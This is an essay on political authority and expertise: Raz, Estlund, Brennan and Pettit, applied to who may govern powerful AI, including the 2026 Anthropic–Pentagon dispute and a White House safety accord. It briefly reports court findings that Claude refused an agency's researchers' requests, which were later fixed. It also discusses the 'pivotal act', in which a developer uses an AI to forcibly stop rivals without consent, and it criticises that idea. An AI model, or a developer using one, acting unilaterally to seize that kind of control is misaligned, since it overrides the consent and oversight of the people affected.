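An adviser who is reliable in one field may not be reliable in another. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time about finance but only 40% about staff, and half of the decisions concern each. His average is 65%, so the owner would do worse by always obeying him than by judging alone. If she obeys him on finance and judges staff matters herself, she is right 80% of the time.

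A company's skill at training AI models would not give it the authority to decide how a country should divide its wealth. Even a model that outperformed people on every test with an answer key might have no special ability to decide how much inequality is acceptable. If people can get better at such decisions, someone would still have to show that the company or its model had done so.

#### When deciding for oneself matters more

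*The Service Conception* treats the normal justification thesis as only the first of at least three conditions an authority must meet. Raz also held that some decisions are more important to make for oneself than to make well. A team of government psychologists might choose a man's friends better than he would, but he should still choose them himself. A son may reasonably pick his mother's birthday present even if her friend would pick a better one.

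It matters that people choose their own friends, but most decisions can be left to those with better judgment. For example, people rely on engineers to judge whether a bridge will hold. People disagree about whether making a country's laws is more like designing a bridge or choosing friends. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. If citizens have a strong enough interest in making their laws together, a ruler who would make slightly better laws has no authority to make the laws for them. It is difficult to say how much worse the citizens' own laws would have to be before the ruler gained that authority.

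### Darwall's objection

Stephen Darwall argued in 2010 that Raz had left out an essential part of authority, which is that people must answer to an authority if they disobey it. A client may make more money by following her financial adviser than by choosing her own investments. If she buys something else, she has been foolish but hasn't wronged him, and he can't demand that she explain herself. The adviser seems to meet Raz's condition without having authority over her.

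Raz replied that a power to impose duties differs from a right to rule, and that his thesis concerns only the power. A person can have a duty to follow someone's directions without owing obedience to that person. This still leaves the client with an odd duty to invest as her adviser directs. Raz could answer that nobody has to pursue financial gain, so the adviser is only recommending what the client should do if she wants more money. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) finds that Raz's reply seems to depend on two principles about knowledge. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism, but they prefer a third account of authority to either Raz's or Darwall's.

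Darwall also objected that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason. A man offered a fortune to believe that the moon is hollow would have a reason to acquire the belief but no evidence that it was true. Similarly, the benefits of treating someone as an authority don't show that he is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this objection is too quick, because for Raz a duty is a certain kind of reason to act, so anyone who has that reason has the duty.

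Thomas Christiano's example of George is harder to answer. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would do the job worse than anyone else they could find, and he slows production most by following their orders. He therefore follows his own reasons better by obeying than by judging each order for himself, so Raz's condition gives the Nazis authority over him, which almost nobody would accept.

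Some philosophers add conditions to exclude cases like George's. Nathan Adams requires an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with giving orders. Other critics think authority can exist only within a minimally just system of cooperation. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz considers adding a special bond between rulers and ruled, which might come from consent or from membership of a community. Each of these additions makes capability one ground of authority among others. Hershovitz goes further in *The Role of Authority*, arguing that being able to play a role is never enough by itself to establish authority.

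### The expert and the boss

David Estlund makes the general objection to rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them, but denies that this entitles those people to rule. Estlund answers "what makes you boss?" to an expert who claims authority because he is right.

Estlund holds that any justification of political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, meaning roughly all reasonable ones, so a racist's objection to equal rights doesn't count. But reasonable people can disagree about who the political experts are. A devout farmer and a secular economist might agree that some people are wiser than others and still reject each other's list of the wise. Rule by the people on either list would then lack a justification that both could accept.

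The requirement depends heavily on who counts as qualified. If the standard is strict, it becomes controversial itself, and the people it excludes can complain that they were never asked. If it is loose, there may be no principle of government, not even democracy, that everyone can accept. Estlund denies that expertise is sufficient for authority, but competence still matters in his theory, because he defends democracy partly on the grounds that he thinks its decisions tend to be better than random ones.

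In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, the distribution of political power according to knowledge. He argues that if jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a woman because they disliked her religion, nobody would have the right to enforce their verdict. Voters also make decisions that can deprive innocent people of their property, liberty or lives. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to be subject to decisions made incompetently or by an incompetent electorate.

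Epistocracy can take forms other than rule by a council of philosophers. A country could give extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, much as John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 to give them to the educated. It could keep equal votes but let a panel of competent citizens veto laws. Brennan also suggests that the government could ask all citizens about their views and circumstances and quiz them on basic facts. It would then estimate statistically what the same population would want if everyone had passed the quiz.

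This last method of Brennan's is meant to answer another of Estlund's objections, that people who pass such tests are likely to be richer and better educated than average and may share prejudices that cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. If 70% of all farmers want a new dam but only 40% of well-informed farmers do, the estimate counts farmers as a group as 40% in favor, and farmers keep their full share of influence. The correction works only for differences that the survey measures. Well-informed farmers may also own bigger farms, and if the survey didn't record farm size, the estimate would count the effect of large landowners' interests as an effect of knowledge.

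Brennan answers Estlund's question directly by arguing that incompetent people have no right to rule, because nobody should have to obey their decisions. He doesn't claim that experts have a right to rule because they know more. His argument treats capability as a minimum condition for ruling, and Estlund's objection to expert rule doesn't refute it. Similarly, a passenger can refuse to fly with an untrained pilot without believing that trained pilots may take him wherever they like.

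However, the reply doesn't explain why citizens who lose their votes should obey those who keep them. If 60 of 100 citizens fail the test, the other 40 make laws for all 100. Brennan could say that everyone started with an equal claim to a share in power and only the 60 lost theirs. But the 60 may still ask for a justification of the test, and that justification would have to meet Estlund's requirement. Brennan suggests that citizens could choose the test democratically, since people often know what competence is even when they lack it. That is possible, but his case for epistocracy rests on how ignorant and partisan most voters are, and such voters would be tempted to choose a test that their opponents fail.

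Brennan's principle requires a minimum level of competence from anyone who governs, including ambitious experts. If nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, nobody is competent to govern with one, and under the principle, people would have a right not to be subject to the attempt.

### The power to prevent a disaster

Some people would accept an expert's authority in an emergency but not at any other time. If an engineer sees that a dam is about to burst and only she can prevent it, she has a duty to act. A person with a duty must be permitted to do what it requires. If saving the valley requires other people to open the gates and leave their homes, she seems to have a right to tell them to.

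The argument supports a liberty to give orders better than it supports a duty to obey them. Estlund uses an example to argue for the duty. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says so that they can help the injured, but he refuses. Estlund thinks the passenger is wrong to refuse consent, and that this gives the attendant authority over him just as if he had agreed. Her competence matters, since he would have no duty to follow directions that made things worse. But her authority also depends on the injured people's needs and on his duty to help them.

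Some philosophers use a larger version of this argument to try to justify states. Functionalist theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, hold that a government is legitimate if its rule is necessary for some end that morality requires people to pursue, such as basic security or justice. Simmons objects that if one state annexed part of another and governed it as justly as it was governed before, the annexation would still seem wrong. Functionalists answer that it seems wrong because real annexations bring violence and injustice. This answer is weaker if the imagined annexation is peaceful.

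Simmons also points out that a duty to pursue an end doesn't always include a duty to obey a particular organisation that pursues it. Someone who ought to support human rights doesn't owe Amnesty International a membership fee, because he could support them in other ways. Functionalists reply that some ends can only be achieved if everyone follows the same plan. Someone evacuating the valley can't choose his own route if doing so blocks the road everyone else is using. The case for obeying a particular leader is therefore strongest in an emergency where people have to act together, have no time to choose a leader, and can see who is able to lead.

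Even then, the right covers only actions that prevent the disaster, and it ends when the danger does. The engineer may order an evacuation, but that gives her no say over the valley's schools afterwards. She also has to use the least coercive means that would work, and she should ask the valley's council first if there is time. A permanent emergency would remove most of these limits, so other people have good reason to check any claim that one exists, particularly when the person making it would gain power.

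Who created the danger also matters. Estlund imagines a dictator's child who gives someone an order, knowing that his father's forces will attack if that person disobeys. The threat is a strong reason to obey, but the child has no authority. Similarly, an arsonist who owns the only fire engine in town has a stronger duty than anyone else to put out his fires, and the townspeople would be wise to follow his directions while the buildings burn, but he gains no authority over them. A company that built a dangerous AI and then offered to protect people from it would likewise have a duty to help, but no right to govern them.

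### Kind masters and social inferiors

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person can be unfree even under a ruler who never makes a bad decision. His central example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him and lets him do as he likes, but could change his mind at any time without answering to anyone. The slave therefore has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls this unchecked power to interfere "domination", whether or not the master uses it.

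A ruler can't remove this objection by becoming more capable. His subjects would be better off but no freer, because they would still depend on his goodwill. They become freer if they can contest his decisions, dismiss him, or force him to follow rules that they control. Rousseau made a related point about despots who promise their subjects a quiet life. He wrote that "tranquillity is found also in dungeons," but that this doesn't make them desirable places to live.

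Niko Kolodny has argued that Pettit's objection proves too much. If somebody's mere ability to interfere makes others unfree, then everyone is unfree, since no constitution can make it impossible for enough neighbours to band together against one person. Pettit can reply that laws and customs make some abuses so difficult and risky that the remaining possibility is harmless. But domination then becomes a matter of degree, and a kind ruler who would be hard to corrupt might dominate his subjects only a little.

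Kolodny's own objection in *Rule Over None* (2014) is to standing inferiority. People have a complaint when a social arrangement ranks them below others, as a caste system or an aristocracy does. Making decisions that bind everyone is an important form of power, so he thinks each citizen should have an equal opportunity to influence them. An epistocracy that gave doctors three votes and cleaners one would rank cleaners below doctors at every election, even if its laws were good for the cleaners.

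Ordinary expertise doesn't create this kind of inferiority. A cleaner who asks a doctor for advice about an infection may ignore it, and she is the doctor's equal again after the appointment. She and the doctor also have the same say over how the health service runs. Under an epistocracy, the doctor's advantage would extend to every law, and the cleaner couldn't opt out of it.

These two objections apply differently to rule by a machine. Kolodny objects to some people standing above others, so his objection applies directly to company directors who govern through an AI system, but less clearly to a system that no person controls. Pettit's objection seems to apply to both, provided the system can have a will of its own, because its subjects would depend on that will however well it treated them.

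Defenders of capability can answer that other things matter besides freedom and equality. Suppose an elected council loses 300 people a year to floods, and a board of engineers with full control of the valley would lose 100. Equality matters a great deal, but 200 extra deaths a year is a lot to accept for it, and the people who drown lose their equal vote too. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, judge political arrangements mainly by their results and would prefer the board if no other arrangement could save as many people.

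The valley probably has better options than these two. The council could appoint the engineers, decide how much flood protection to pay for, publish the board's record and keep the power to dismiss its members. If 110 people a year died under that arrangement, it would save 190 of the 200 lives, and the residents would still control the people who run the dam. The engineers would get their posts for their skill, but their right to give orders would come from the council.

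## Who may decide about powerful AI

In the valley, the council hired the engineers and could dismiss them, so everyone knew the engineers answered to the council. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about who answered to whom when they argued over what the armed forces could do with Claude, the company's AI model. Each accused the other of claiming a power it had no right to.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

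Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, didn't treat these terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

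In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for objecting to the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to run them. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei believed this was legal only because the law had not caught up. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

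Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted either use and said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to Common Dreams. If both sides meant what they said, no planned operation depended on the outcome, and they were arguing about who had final authority. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was thus treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

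Anthropic refused. As the deadline approached, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had called Amodei a liar with a "god complex". In a post on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote, "WE will decide the fate of our Country". Hegseth, in his own post, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes both posts in full.

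Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the department's use of its model were purely contractual, so "veto" is too strong a word for them. Anthropic couldn't enforce the limits technically or see how the department used the model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. In 2016, the drug company Pfizer similarly barred American prisons from using its products in executions. The states kept their legal power to execute people but had to look for other drugs or methods.

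Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from, which weakens his charge. It would be stronger against a company far ahead of its rivals, because if only one supplier can do a job, its refusal prevents the government from getting that job done.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a better argument for the government, objecting to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. If a drone loses its radio link and picks its final target without an operator, the army and the company might disagree about whether this counts as autonomous warfare, and a commander can't wait for lawyers to settle it. That is a good reason to demand a clearer contract or buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a contractor that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude to answer customer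 emails.

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the second court distinguished its case from the first.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a supply chain risk | An adversary | Any person, even without hostile intent |
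| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The government's failure to follow required procedures | Harmed Anthropic | Made no difference |
| Result | Label unlawful | Label upheld, by two judges to one |

The Washington judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had looked at what appear to be the same refusals. They came from the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. But the judges had a point. A company that trains a model can influence what the model will refuse to do, even after losing all access to it, and this is easy to miss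 if one looks only at the contract.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided two days later, but Morse thought it would probably agree to one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

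Unlike a company, an elected government has a claim to direct the army, and Amodei didn't dispute this. But that doesn't give the government the right to ruin a supplier that declines to help. In March, Lin declined to say whether the company or the department should judge which uses are safe, because she considered that a question of public policy.

Congress could answer this question, and Amodei's own complaint that the law is outdated is a reason to ask Congress to do so. A company's terms of service are weak protection for the public. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on the day Amodei met Hegseth, and it could drop its surveillance clause too. A law against AI surveillance of Americans would also cover the suppliers who have accepted "all lawful uses".

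### Whether authority will follow force

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in his newsletter, Stratechery, shortly after the February deadline that rights will matter little in disputes like this, because law works only where someone can enforce it. He argued that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, it will resemble nuclear weapons, and no government able to seize or destroy a private company would let that company set terms for a nuclear weapon. He concluded that Anthropic should expect to submit, whatever the merits of its position.

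This prediction is plausible, and a company that builds something worth seizing would be foolish to ignore it. It doesn't show that the seizure would be right, for the reasons Rousseau gave. It is also incomplete as a prediction, since a president can use force only through soldiers, officials and prosecutors, who obey him largely because they think his orders are lawful.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he promptly returned them, though he commanded an army and the Court had no means of forcing him to. Similarly, Lin's injunction against one of the two labels on Anthropic remained in force after the government won its case over the other.

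This reply would be much weaker if machines replaced the soldiers and officials. An officer who wants to fire on a crowd needs dozens of people to take part, and some may refuse, but with a thousand autonomous drones he can act alone. Amodei touches on this in his statement when he warns that such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops do. The use of AI he refused to allow could therefore make force much less dependent on law.

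### Pivotal acts

A developer far enough ahead might try to settle the matter before any government could react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, popularised the term "pivotal act" for an action by which the first developer of a powerful, controllable AI stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is an AI that makes microscopic machines to melt every graphics chip in the world. He didn't recommend that particular act, but used it to show roughly how much power a real one would need.

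The argument for a pivotal act has four steps:

1. An uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone.
2. If one careful developer succeeds, careless ones will follow within months or a few years.
3. Governments won't stop the careless ones in time.
4. The first developer must therefore stop them itself, without asking permission.

This is the clearest case of treating capability as a right to govern, because the developer's permission to act comes only from its ability to act.

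Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who also takes the danger of extinction seriously, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other companies and states that learn of it have reason to race harder or to attack first. Inside the company, people who object to forcibly shutting down everyone else may leave or stop speaking freely, which would make the company worse at noticing its own mistakes just as they become more dangerous.

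Critch also denied that the fourth step follows from the others. The world may need someone to stop dangerous AI projects, but it needn't be the company that builds the first powerful AI. That company could give governments evidence of the danger and better tools for detecting violations. He later proposed aiming for a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions bring about the same result.

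Believers in the third step will answer that a process takes too long, which is the central point of disagreement. Critch can't prove that governments would act in time. But a system able to find and melt every chip on Earth should also be able to help its owners convince a few governments that the danger is real. If it can't do that, there is less reason to trust it with the harder task of destroying the chips.

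The plan is also riskier if several developers adopt it. Suppose five of them each reserve the right to act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its AI is under control. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 41%.

An engineer who orders an evacuation can give up her emergency powers once the dam is safe. A developer that melted the world's chips couldn't, because other people would start rebuilding the factories the next day. It would have to watch them and destroy their work repeatedly for as long as the danger lasted, which would amount to governing without anyone's consent. MIRI's leaders now campaign instead for a treaty, which at least requires the consent of the states that join it.

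### The White House accord

Trump took a very different view of companies' authority in September. On the 29th, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised four layers of control:

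- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to set standards.

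A company could therefore choose an auditor that asks easy questions. American accounting had a similar weakness until 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a board that inspects the auditors of public companies and can punish them, but the accord has no equivalent.

The accord is still better than nothing. Six competitors have publicly accepted outside assessment, and American consumer law can penalise a company that deceives its customers about what it does. The text also leaves room for legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A year of voluntary audits could show legislators which tests are useful.

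But the accord is hard to reconcile with what Trump said in February, that he would not let Anthropic decide how the army uses a model. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves the companies to decide whether a model is safe enough to build. That decision could affect far more people than a clause in a defence contract.

The government has its own process for reviewing frontier models, but it is confidential. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the process, which gives the government priority access to new systems. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials are checking the companies' safety work or mainly getting early use of their products.

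### Two states deciding for the rest

Even strict American regulation would leave most of the world without a vote. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people. MIRI's draft treaty would begin with a council of these two countries, and the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September includes only them. Guterres saw power passing from states to companies. A deal between Washington and Beijing would return some of it to states, but hardly any to Barbados, which co-hosted with him at Bridgetown and has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier developer.

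The American government presents its rejection of global rules as a defence of such countries. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, recommended rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". A country gains some independence by running American models on its own computers. But in June an American order cut off Europeans' access to Anthropic's best models overnight, and a smaller customer would have even less influence over the next order.

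Defenders of a two-power agreement can answer that only these two states could stop the race soon, and that 190 governments might argue for a decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for a compromise. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and countries without nuclear weapons then bargained over the text. They won promises of help with nuclear power and of disarmament negotiations, and a review after 25 years of whether the treaty should continue. Each country also decided for itself whether to join.

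The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has two weaknesses as a precedent. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear countries gave up their best bargaining tool before the nuclear powers had fulfilled the promise of disarmament. India also never signed the treaty and went on to build a bomb. The treaty survived, but a single holdout might be enough to defeat an agreement to prevent superintelligence, so its members would be tempted to use force against countries that had never consented to it.

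### A regulator strong enough to stop the race

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data company Palantir, doesn't deny that some technology is dangerous, but he thinks the power to stop it may be worse. He put this in Christian terms in an interview with the New York Times in June 2025 and in lectures in San Francisco that autumn, suggesting that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering to prevent it. In his account, people frightened of nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI would accept a world government strong enough to halt science.

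Thiel's argument against world government doesn't depend on the Antichrist. People can flee a bad national government, and other countries can oppose it, but a bad world government would leave nowhere to flee and no other country to oppose it. It could also use any new danger to justify keeping its powers. The details of verification support his argument, because inspectors enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's would need the right to search almost any large building in the world.

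One answer is to divide the regulator's powers. An inspectorate could look for violations, a separate panel could decide whether one had occurred, and member states could impose the penalties. The IAEA works roughly like this, since it reports violations to the UN Security Council and can't punish anyone itself. Dividing powers makes abuse harder, but it also slows action, and any permanent member of the Security Council can block a penalty.

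A narrow mandate would also help. A regulator that may count chips and stop training runs, but may not own large computers or train models, can do little with AI itself. A company with a superintelligence would have a much more dangerous kind of power. This difference would disappear if the regulator also ran a joint project to build superintelligence safely, as some proposals for a later stage suggest.

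Courts can make even a global body change its procedures, though it may take years. In 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and European governments froze his assets without letting him see the evidence. The European Court of Justice struck down the European measure in 2008. The Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases the next year, and removed Kadi from the list in 2012, eleven years after adding him.

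If a regulator's powers expire on a set date, its supporters must make the case for them again. Congress attached expiry dates to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It made 14 permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date therefore limits a regulator only if renewal is difficult, such as when it requires a two-thirds vote of the members.

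These safeguards work best for a short agreement with a high limit, which needs the least intrusive inspections. Thiel's objection is serious against a treaty as long and strict as MIRI's, whose inspectors would need ever wider powers. But letting the race continue could also produce a power that nobody can escape, because a company or state that wins a decisive advantage will not be bound by any charter, court or expiry date.

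### Public participation so far

Some AI companies have asked the public to help write the rules for their models. The best-documented attempt is *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. The software grouped people who voted alike and identified statements that had support across the groups.

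The researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They trained one small model on this list and another on Anthropic's. The two lists overlapped by about half, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list did about as well as the other in tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias across nine social categories. These results are evidence against the common worry that letting amateurs write the rules makes a model noticeably worse.

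The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Anthropic's own staff, with comments from some outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design democratic methods for setting AI rules. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It reported that they mostly agreed with its existing rules, and it changed some of the rules they disagreed with.

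A well-chosen sample of a thousand people is enough for an accurate survey, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. These exercises answer only half of Leo XIV's objection, because they let a few people take part but gave nobody a way to contest the result.

Public consultation offers more accountability when a government runs it, because voters can remove the officials being advised. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and brought together about 450 people online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of them made with AI. Participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to share liability for victims' losses. Their recommendations were not binding, but parliament passed a law with both measures that July.

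Nobody has used a randomly selected assembly to decide whether to build superintelligence, although the Future of Life Institute wants "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds it. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the whole world, they would get about 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans, and usually nobody from Barbados. Some participants couldn't safely criticise their own governments.
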